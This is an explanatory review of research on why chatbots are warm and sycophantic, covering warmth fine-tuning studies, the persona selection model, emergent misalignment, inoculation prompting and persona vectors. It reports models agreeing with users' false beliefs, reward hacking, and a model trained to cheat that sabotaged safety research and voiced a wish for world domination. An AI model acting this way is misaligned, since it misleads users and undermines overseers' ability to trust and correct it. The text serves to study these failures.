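The human writing that models imitate contains a lot of kindness, politeness and flattery. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *The persona selection model* that human-like behavior is the default after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At that point the model can already act as a rudimentary assistant by continuing a dialogue in which the Assistant persona answers questions. On this view, post-training refines the persona without changing its basic nature.

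Imitation explains where a chatbot's friendly phrases come from better than why it uses them so consistently, since human writing also contains plenty of coldness and abuse. Something has to select the friendly character, and either ratings or written examples can do so. Before any reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains its models to reproduce a broad set of ideal replies from people or existing models, and a model can learn a friendly tone directly from these replies. In 2024, Williams and colleagues judged it still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much was already present in the text that models first learn from.

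Developers also train for warmth deliberately. Anthropic says it trains Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically" and to have good character. This weakens any claim that warmth is an accidental result of ratings, but developers can also use ratings to produce the warmth they want. If a developer instructs a judge model to favor warmth, the ratings reflect the developer's own preference.

Models can also become more agreeable without anyone rating their replies. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, increased sycophancy by fine-tuning models for warmth.

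Agreement can even increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on messages containing claims that a model shouldn't simply endorse. They then added a one-paragraph profile of the user before the same messages. When the profile matched the message's author, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

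| Context before the message, in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

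A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding a paragraph about a person. Personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different user. The matching profile had almost the same effect on high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.94 points), which suggests that the models didn't become more careful when a mistake would matter more.

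The average increase is more than twice the gap that opposite judge instructions produced in the same researchers' training experiment. The comparison is loose because that experiment used one small model, while these results come from 14 larger ones. The profiles and messages were also synthetic, and a deployed chatbot's memory may be sparser or less accurate. But the effect of personalization is clearly large enough to matter, which is a reason to take seriously OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to GPT-4o's problems.

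Adding a profile changes no parameters, so ratings can't be the immediate cause of the increase, but they could still be why models respond to profiles this way. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models learned to treat users differently depending on their favorite color because this earned better ratings. Nobody has shown that the 14 commercial and open models became sensitive to profiles in the same way. They could plausibly have learned it instead by imitating people, who also adjust what they say to their listener.

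The 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement also varied before the researchers added any profile, from 0.18% to 47.88%. If training on approval inevitably led to sycophancy, a rate as low as 0.18% would be surprising in a commercial assistant. The developers' other choices evidently matter a great deal.

### How much approval explains

A developer could measure the contribution of ratings by counting warm replies after each stage of training. Suppose 30% of a model's replies are warm after it learns to predict text, 80% after it learns from example replies, and 95% after it learns from ratings. The examples multiplied the odds of a warm reply by about 9, and the ratings by almost 5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts contain no such figures, so any exact percentage for approval's share would be a guess.

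The evidence still supports different answers for tone and for agreement. Ratings are probably a secondary cause of current chatbots' friendly tone. Developers say they train for warmth, and they can adjust it with a system prompt. Raters have also shown little preference for friendly wording by itself. Users' approval affects tone mostly because companies listen to what their customers want.

Approval is a more plausible cause of false reassurance and agreement with mistakes. Developers don't ask for these behaviors, and OpenAI's published rules explicitly discourage sycophancy. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, models became deceptive when the reward was immediate approval, and honesty improved when raters learned the outcome before giving their ratings. Approval is still not the only cause, since a single paragraph about the user can also affect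 how a model responds. Dropping user ratings from training would probably leave chatbots about as friendly as they are now, but it might make them less likely to tell someone that a failed booking had gone through.

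## Does training a warm tone change more than tone?

If a chatbot's friendly tone is independent of its tendency to agree with mistakes, a developer can ask for a friendly tone and train against the agreement. The decoupling argument also relies on this separation, since in its simplest form training makes a model warmer without changing its conduct. Both ideas fail if learning to sound warmer also changes a model's answers.

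### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. The conversations contained 3,667 replies and were balanced across several kinds of request. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its exact meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1 in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce examples without anyone rating what it writes.

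The researchers tracked warmth during training with an automatic score. It compares the probability that a small language model assigns to a text after a phrase such as "My friend said" with the probability after "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. People who read the outputs also judged the new versions warmer.

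All four tests had answers that a grader could check. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. Disinfo has 125 prompts that invite a model to promote conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but in an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model replied that it was fascinating how coughing could sometimes bring relief.

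The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship to the model or what was at stake. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship to the model (closeness, superiority or deference) | 6.55 |
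| Deference or admiration only | 5.24 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made a significant difference by itself, but anger, happiness and closeness did not. A sad user may especially need a reliable answer.

### How large the effect is

The abstract gives a much larger range, with warm models' error rates 10 to 30 points higher. No average in the table exceeds 12.1, and none of the four task averages reaches 10. The range most likely describes particular combinations of model, task and context. The losses differed greatly between models. In one of the study's charts, the scale ends near a loss of 6 points for GPT-4o and near 25 for Qwen.

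The regression behind the 7.43 figure also shows that the typical effect cannot produce rises of that size. Its coefficient for warmth training is 0.4266 in log-odds, so if $p$ is an original model's chance of error and $p'$ the warm model's,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{0.4266}\,\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.53\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under this formula, an error rate of 4% becomes 6%, and one of 35% becomes 45%. The largest possible rise, from any starting rate, is just under 11 points. For a rise of 30 points, the odds of an error would have to be at least 3.4 times as high. Such cases may well exist, but a user of a typical warm model should expect closer to 7 extra errors per hundred questions.

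The same arithmetic applies to the figure for false beliefs. In that part of the analysis, the gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points when the user stated no belief and expressed no emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 extra errors are associated with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Some of those 4 would appear even if warm models were no more eager to agree. A suggested wrong answer raises every model's error rate, and multiplying the odds of error by the same factor produces a bigger gap when the error rate is 40% than when it is 15%. The evidence that warmth training makes models less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it specifically makes them more sycophantic.

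### Checks on the explanation

Fine-tuning for any purpose can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

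In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. They made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran this check on only Qwen and the larger Llama. They later added GPT-4o, but cold training made it unstable, so they had to train it more gently than its warm counterpart. Its good results are therefore weaker evidence than those of the other two.

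The researchers also tried to make the models warmer without training, by putting the same instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy fell by less than it did with training, and less consistently, but when the user stated a false belief it still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

It is less certain that the training changed only tone. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but even if all 50 had kept their content, up to about 6% of all the rewrites could have lost some. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance, which goes beyond friendly wording. A model trained on such replies might become more likely to validate users' beliefs as well.

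### A control that left the tone alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the declines attributed to warmth come from the training data. The ShareGPT training data consists of long, meandering chats, while the tests consist of single factual questions. This mismatch, known as distribution shift, may make a model trained on the chats worse at the questions, whatever the tone of the replies.

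They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size (15,870 conversations) and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies, the second made every reply warm, and the third matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm for users' mistakes, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm for emotional ones. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 11 benchmarks.

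Training on the unaltered replies lowered accuracy as much as the other versions did. Llama lost 14 points on GSM8K and 9 on TruthfulQA. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 27 points on GSM8K and 14 on TriviaQA, more than it lost from warm training. Across the three models and the benchmarks both studies used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the tone unchanged, 5.9 with uniform warmth and 5.8 with adapted tone. Ibrahim and colleagues found an average loss of 7.3 points on the same three tasks, so a loss of roughly that size can evidently occur without added warmth.

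Shi and colleagues then put together 4,803 examples that resembled the benchmarks more closely, including training questions from some of them. With this task-aligned data, uniform warmth lowered scores on the three factual benchmarks by less than one point on average. The damage to factual recall in small models therefore seems to depend mainly on the training data.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which trained on the same mismatched chats as the warm ones. If the mismatch alone were responsible, the cold models should have lost about as much accuracy. But cold replies are short and direct, like the answers a benchmark expects, so the cold style may have compensated for the mismatch. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

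The two controls also used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of three larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones, which may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate and far more data, though they made one pass through it instead of two. Their unaltered replies came from ShareGPT, while a language model had rewritten the warm ones and may also have tidied them up. Perhaps small models lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning on chats, while larger ones lose it mainly from warmth. Testing this would require training the same large model on original, cold and warm replies.

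Warm instructions in a prompt can also change a model's answers, for better or worse. No training takes place, so distribution shift cannot be the cause. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its accuracy fell from 43% to 22% on a medical reasoning test and from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, however, it rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped a weak model organize its work.

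### Honesty under pressure

Factual recall is a poor guide to intent because a model can fail to recall a fact without serving anyone else's interests. A better guide is MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states when asked plainly with what it writes under pressure. In one item, a user demands a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A model can write the article even if it states, when asked plainly, that the landing was real. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more honest replies.

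| Change in MASK score, from Shi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, tone unchanged | −0.16 | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| ShareGPT, uniform warmth | −0.08 | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| ShareGPT, adapted tone | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.04 |
| Task-aligned, uniform warmth | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Task-aligned, adapted tone | −0.08 | +0.20 | −0.06 |

On the ShareGPT data, uniform warmth left every model slightly more honest than training on the unaltered replies did, which supports Shi and colleagues. But on the task-aligned data, which was meant to limit side effects, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models even though it hardly affected their factual accuracy.

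Shi and colleagues did not train a version with neutral replies on the task-aligned data, so their results can't show how much of these losses would have occurred without warmth. But the comparison between warm and adapted tone holds the users' messages constant, and adapted tone scored higher in all six comparisons. With only 125 items, chance could shift the difference between two models by about 0.12 in either direction, so some of the individual gaps are weak evidence, but the consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that "warmth is not the root cause", but their honesty scores depend heavily on where the warmth is applied.

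The adapted replies probably differed in content too. Following an instruction to be firm when a user is mistaken partly means correcting the mistake, so models trained on those replies practiced disagreeing as well as sounding firm. They also became less warm in some respects. All three models trained on the adapted ShareGPT replies scored lower than their originals for empathy in counseling conversations.

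The findings about emotion conflict as well. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to benchmark questions and found that honesty improved in all six models they tested, including those trained on uniformly warm replies. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six, partly because the untrained Llama sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether emotion widened the gap between a warm model and its original, which is a slightly different question. Even so, it would be rash to assume that every warm model becomes less truthful when its user is sad.

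### Warm replies that hold firm

Most friendly conversations contain no requests that a kind person should refuse. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, suspect that models therefore learn warmth and compliance together. They used a language model to rewrite users' messages so that the users seemed skeptical, blunt and hard to please, which psychologists call low agreeableness. They paired these messages with replies that stayed warm and calmed the conversation down. The data contained no harmful requests and no explicit refusals.

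Cheung and Yang trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with a new method and compared them with models trained on ordinary warm rewrites of the same source. Training on the ordinary rewrites made two of the four comply with harmful requests more often than their originals, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found refusals unchanged. The new method reduced harmful compliance in all four, and all four still scored as warmer than their originals. This added warmth required the warm replies, since two of the models became colder when only the users' messages were rewritten.

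The effect on safety is less certain than this suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three of eight differences from ordinary warmth training were significant, and neither of Qwen's was. The researchers also chose low agreeableness from ten options by testing them on Llama, the model that later improved most. They counted a reply as harmful if it lacked certain stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". In their example of a warm refusal, the model responds to a request for a method of torture as if it didn't understand the question, and offers to help if the user explains. A model that has learned to apologize and deflect could score well on such a test without becoming much safer.

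Cheung and Yang did not measure factual accuracy or sycophancy, so they have not shown that their method avoids the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Their results do suggest that the other effects of training for warmth depend on the examples a model learns from.

Warmth and agreement can also vary separately in newer and much larger models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores the two on separate scales. Suppose a user insists that the earth is flat and adds that friends have just humiliated them for saying so. A good reply says that the earth is round and takes the humiliation seriously. A reply that agrees to comfort the user fails on sycophancy, and one that lectures about physics and ignores the hurt fails on what the researchers call calibrated validation. Some earlier tests, including ELEPHANT, treat acknowledging a user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy,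 so a reply can fail them just for being kind.

In FIGS, a language model plays a user who pushes back over five messages, and another model judges the conversation. Eight leading models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios written to test it. These rates overstate everyday failure, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that one of the eight models had failed. Seven of the models failed on validation, by ignoring or misrepresenting users' feelings, in 5.5% or less of the scenarios that tested for it. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.4% of them, though it had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 26.2%. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic almost as rarely, at 27.4%, and failed on validation in only 0.9%, which suggests that a model can avoid sycophancy without ignoring users' feelings.

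| System prompt, results for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Hold firm and acknowledge feelings | 24.9% | about 1% |

When Pulipaka and colleagues told the eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy dropped sharply but validation failures rose in every model. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and attention to feelings, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models they tried it on, and those models remained at least as good at validation as before. The researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. It also reduced the trade-off without removing it, since the accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy.

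Validation in FIGS differs slightly from warmth because it also penalizes gushing sympathy that the user's story does not support. But a reply that passes on both scales would usually come across as well-meaning, and deservedly so. It corresponds to the warm and sound reply in the earlier example of four kinds of reply.

### What the side effects mean for the argument

If these results hold, the simplest version of the decoupling argument is wrong, because training models to sound warm also changed how they behaved. The opposing view, that trained traits affect other behavior, correctly predicts an effect of this kind. One possible explanation is that training for warmth shifts the whole Assistant persona.

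But the side effects undermine warmth as a sign of good intent, which that view was meant to defend. Someone choosing between an original model and its warm version should expect the warm one to be wrong more often, especially when that person is upset. Warmth would then count slightly against the model, as in the earlier example where well-meaning models were warm less often than others.

This applies most directly to pairs of models that differ only in warmth training. It does not mean that a warm chatbot from one company is less accurate than a plain one from another, because companies' models differ in many other ways. GPT-6 Astra's results in FIGS also show how little we can infer from warmth alone. The extra errors with sad users are more troubling than ordinary failures of recall because they depend on who is asking, even though the facts are the same.

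The experiments with adapted tone and disagreeable users suggest that the bad side effects of training for warmth are not inevitable. If warm examples seldom involve disagreement, a model may learn warmth and deference together. Examples in which a kind reply also corrects someone could teach it to be warm without deferring. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on the replies of skilled therapists for this reason, though they have not tested it.

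Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on rewritten text, without ratings or rewards, so warmth training can reduce accuracy without any pressure to please a rater. But the experiment doesn't establish whether earlier training on approval contributed. All five original models had already been through their developers' post-training, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness at that stage, leaving a habit for warmth training to amplify. The alternative is their original hypothesis, that the association between warmth and inaccuracy comes from human writing.

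Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment in which ratings drove the training. A judge model scored replies mainly for empathy, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to raise those scores. Its replies became more empathetic, its mathematics didn't change, and its scores for honesty and general knowledge each fell by about 0.06. This is only weak evidence that training for warmth affects more than tone, because there was a single training run and the drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight of 125 items. A more decisive test would use the same warm examples to train a model that had learned to predict text but had never been trained on ratings. If it also became less accurate, the association between warmth and inaccuracy must come from human writing or from the examples themselves.

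## The view that trained character shapes other behavior

Training models for warmth changed how accurately they answered questions, even though the training examples were meant to change only their tone. The persona selection model is one proposed explanation for such side effects. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set it out in February 2026 and credit earlier writers with the ideas behind it.

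### From many characters to one

To predict text well, a language model has to predict what people will do. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of David's ambitions. After training on a vast amount of writing, it can produce the words of many characters, including real people, fictional people and science fiction robots.

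Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant persona. When post-training begins, many kinds of assistant are still possible, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. According to the persona selection model, each training example shifts the model toward the characters who would probably have given that reply. The shift works like Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is the reply that training reinforces and $c$ is a possible character, then

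$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Anthropic adds that the result is still a mixture of characters, so different conversations can bring out different versions of the Assistant. The last premise is that the Assistant's character largely determines how the chatbot behaves, including in situations its training did not cover.

A developer who accepts this view has to ask whether a training reply is good and also what sort of person would have written it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. The chatbot could say that it has no system prompt or that it can't disclose the prompt. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Anthropic therefore predicts that training on the first reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

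### What a warm reply implies about its author

A warm reply could come from a character who cares about the user or from a flatterer. These two characters resemble Cotra's Saint and Sycophant, who can earn the same ratings. The persona selection model adds a claim about which training examples would favor one over the other. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reply that training reinforces | Chance that a caring character would write it | Chance that a flatterer would write it | Effect on the odds of a caring character |
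|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates a user on a new job | 90% | 90% | None |
| Praises an average essay and mentions no faults | 40% | 90% | Multiplied by 0.44 |
| Kindly points out that a business plan omits the rent | 60% | 5% | Multiplied by 12 |

Training on a thousand congratulations would make the model warmer without favoring either character. But if the two characters start out equally likely, ten replies of unqualified praise would reduce the odds of the caring character to about 1 to 3,300, even though a caring person might have written any of the ten. Adding four replies like the one about the rent would raise those odds to about 6 to 1.

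Real training is much less exact than this, but the example shows why the persona selection model gives no general reason to expect warmth training to improve a model's intent. The outcome depends on how often the rewarded replies tell users something they do not want to hear. Consistent with this prediction, Shi and colleagues found that models trained to be firm about users' mistakes scored higher for honesty than models trained to be warm in every reply.

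Rewarding warmth could also favor a character who hides things. A developer might train a chatbot to express the emotions users like best, so that it sounds eager to help even when a user is abusive. Few people would feel eager in that position. Anthropic suggests that such examples would favor a character who is frustrated and lies about it. This might make the Assistant more deceptive in general, although the researchers hope the deception would extend only to white lies. This is a prediction from the theory, not an experimental result.

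### Insecure code and malicious advice

Much of the evidence that training on one behavior can change others comes from models trained on harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code containing a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. As the researchers expected, the trained model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

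The trained model also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used the original GPT-4o to judge the answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In some answers it said AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

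In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it explicitly, for example for teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. They conclude that the intent the assistant appears to have during training may matter more than the content of its replies. Writing vulnerable code for a security class is helpful, even though someone who slips the same lines into a stranger's medical app may well be malicious.

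The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could have missed the change. Users could likewise miss a change in intent if they judged only by tone.

Training on replies that were harmless in themselves could also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these sequences. The trained models sometimes gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. Format also mattered for the models trained on insecure code, which were more misaligned when they had to answer in a Python template. So the training did not simply give the models a new character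 that behaved the same way everywhere.

Emergent misalignment also occurred in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had never been through post-training, so a model can link bad code with other bad behavior without being trained on ratings. The evidence from this model is less clear because it answered every question with code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a web application, and it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

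### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A commenter on Anthropic's post objected that the persona selection model would have fit just as well if emergent misalignment had not occurred and a model trained to write insecure code had stayed friendly, since most people who write such code are inexperienced and mean no harm. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that the theory predicts only that malicious behavior will become more common, even if it remains rare.

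Bayes' rule supports this second point, because any reply that malicious characters are more likely to write raises their probability. Taken literally, though, the rule predicts far too large a change. Suppose malicious characters start with a probability of 1% and are 20 times as likely as others to write such code. One example would raise their probability to 17%, and a second to 80%. After 6,000 examples it would be almost 100%, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. The gap might be smaller than it looks, since a malicious character could often hide its malice, and training on bad code also favors careless and sarcastic characters. Even so, Anthropic considers the strict view that fine-tuning amounts to updating a prediction about the author somewhat too strong for the evidence.

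Anthropic also cites a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The commenter admitted that this case was hard to reconcile with the objection, but still wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance. Warmth would be a good subject for such a prediction, because the theory implies that training a model on warm replies that include corrections should make it more honest in unrelated tasks than training it on equally warm replies that never disagree.

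### Changing what the examples imply

Developers can use the method of the control experiment, in which the user requests insecure code, as a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training data, then remove it after training. Anthropic compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

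In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often used capitals after the researchers removed the instruction, but it answered in English.

They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, replies that cheat to get a high score, and replies that express unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the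 instruction's meaning mattered. Anthropic reports a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented the talk of world domination.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In terms of Bayes' rule, any obedient character might write insecure code when told to be evil, so the code is no longer evidence of a malicious character.

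Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and a system prompt about code security could bring the behavior back. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't know whether inoculation works in reinforcement learning, including RLHF.

The dataset of unpopular tastes is hard to reconcile with the persona selection model. Its replies express preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, that do not obviously suggest malice. Tan and colleagues propose that the language model nevertheless associates these replies with bad intent. Another possibility is that training on anything unusual for the Assistant weakens that character and lets other characters appear, regardless of what the examples imply about their author.

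A developer could try to use inoculation to separate warmth from deference by training on friendly conversations with an instruction such as "You agree with users even when they are wrong" and removing the instruction afterward. Tan and colleagues did not test this. Their method could also have an unwelcome effect if the training data includes an instruction to be warm. The instruction would explain the warm replies, so they need not imply anything about the character who writes them. The model might learn to sound warm only when asked, which is close to the outcome described in the decoupling argument.

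### Traits inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of character in a model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in these activations, and researchers can strengthen a trait by adding some amount of its direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the direction for the trait and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the trait.

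In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues identified directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Anthropic, they found that training data and system prompts can both move a model along these directions. This supports the idea that training selects from characters the model can already produce, because a prompt can bring out the same traits without changing any parameters. In their review of later work, Betley and colleagues note that adding or subtracting the vectors during or after training also changes how much emergent misalignment occurs.

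In another 2025 study, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behavior of misaligned versions of GPT-4o. According to Anthropic, the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad examples therefore seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from human writing.

Persona vectors could help test whether warmth is only superficial. A researcher could train a model on friendly replies and measure how far it shifts along the sycophancy vector. The result would not settle the question of intent, because sycophancy and evil have separate vectors, and a model could become more sycophantic without becoming malicious. Anthropic also warns that features kept from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find them more often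 and overestimate the evidence for the persona selection model.

*The Assistant Axis* reports a direction in the activations of several models that measures how close a model is to its usual Assistant persona. Moving the activations toward the Assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behavior, while moving them away makes the model more likely to identify as something else. Models sometimes drift away without this intervention and start to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. Anthropic notes that emotional conversations can cause this drift. Users probably care most about warmth in these conversations, so the character they have come to trust may be least stable there.

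### Giving a model a character on purpose

Companies that use character training don't publish the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and used it to give 11 characters to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model read the statements and answered prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without seeing the statements. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. They trained it on these as well, to fill in details of the character that the statements had left out.

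The "flourishing" character, which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, is close to the caring friend. The "loving" character is close to the flatterer. It validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support, as a caring friend would too, but its short description doesn't mention unwelcome truths.

To measure the effect of training, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then replied to an ordinary user's message, and a judge model identified the trait. From 25,000 of these choices among about 150 traits, the researchers ranked the traits using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Both the flourishing and the loving characters made models less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing models favored ethics more and sycophancy less, while the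 loving ones were gentler and more contemplative. Across the characters, training made the three models' preferences more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

The persona selection model would predict the difference in sycophancy. But candor was part of the flourishing character from the start, so the result mainly shows that the training worked and is weak evidence that it spread to untrained traits. The test also measures which traits a model prefers rather than how it behaves, so a model could avoid the "sycophantic" option and still agree with a user's mistake.

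Maiya and colleagues also tested the characters with adversarial prompts designed to make a model drop a superficial role. Trained characters withstood these prompts better than characters produced by a system prompt or by adding a direction to the model's activations. This is evidence that training changed the model's default manner rather than only teaching it a role to play on request.

The character training research is weaker evidence of a change beyond style. The researchers write that character training changes "manner over content". When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one short sentence, and the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions also refused, each in its own style. Character training also had little or no effect on scores on common benchmarks of general capabilities. That doesn't rule out accuracy losses like those Ibrahim and colleagues found,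 because most of their warm models also kept their scores on broad exams.

### Whether good traits spread as bad ones do

If training on insecure code can make a model malicious, training on considerate replies might make it better behaved in general. The experiments on emergent misalignment couldn't easily detect such an improvement, because the original GPT-4o already gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

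Good examples might also have a smaller effect than bad ones, even if both work through the same mechanism. Suppose a model is already 95% likely to enact a well-meaning character. Training it on a reply that such a character is twice as likely to write as a bad one raises that figure only to 97%, while a reply that a bad character is 20 times as likely to write lowers it to 49%. Polite replies are expected from a chatbot, so each one reveals little about its author. Training an already friendly assistant on one more friendly reply should therefore change its character little in either direction.

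The study by Wang and colleagues suggests that good behavior can spread. Misaligned models improved after further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples, even when those examples came from a different field. Betley and colleagues present this as a possible remedy for emergent misalignment. The improvement is nearly the reverse of the original effect, although restoring a character that a model recently had may be easier than creating a better one.

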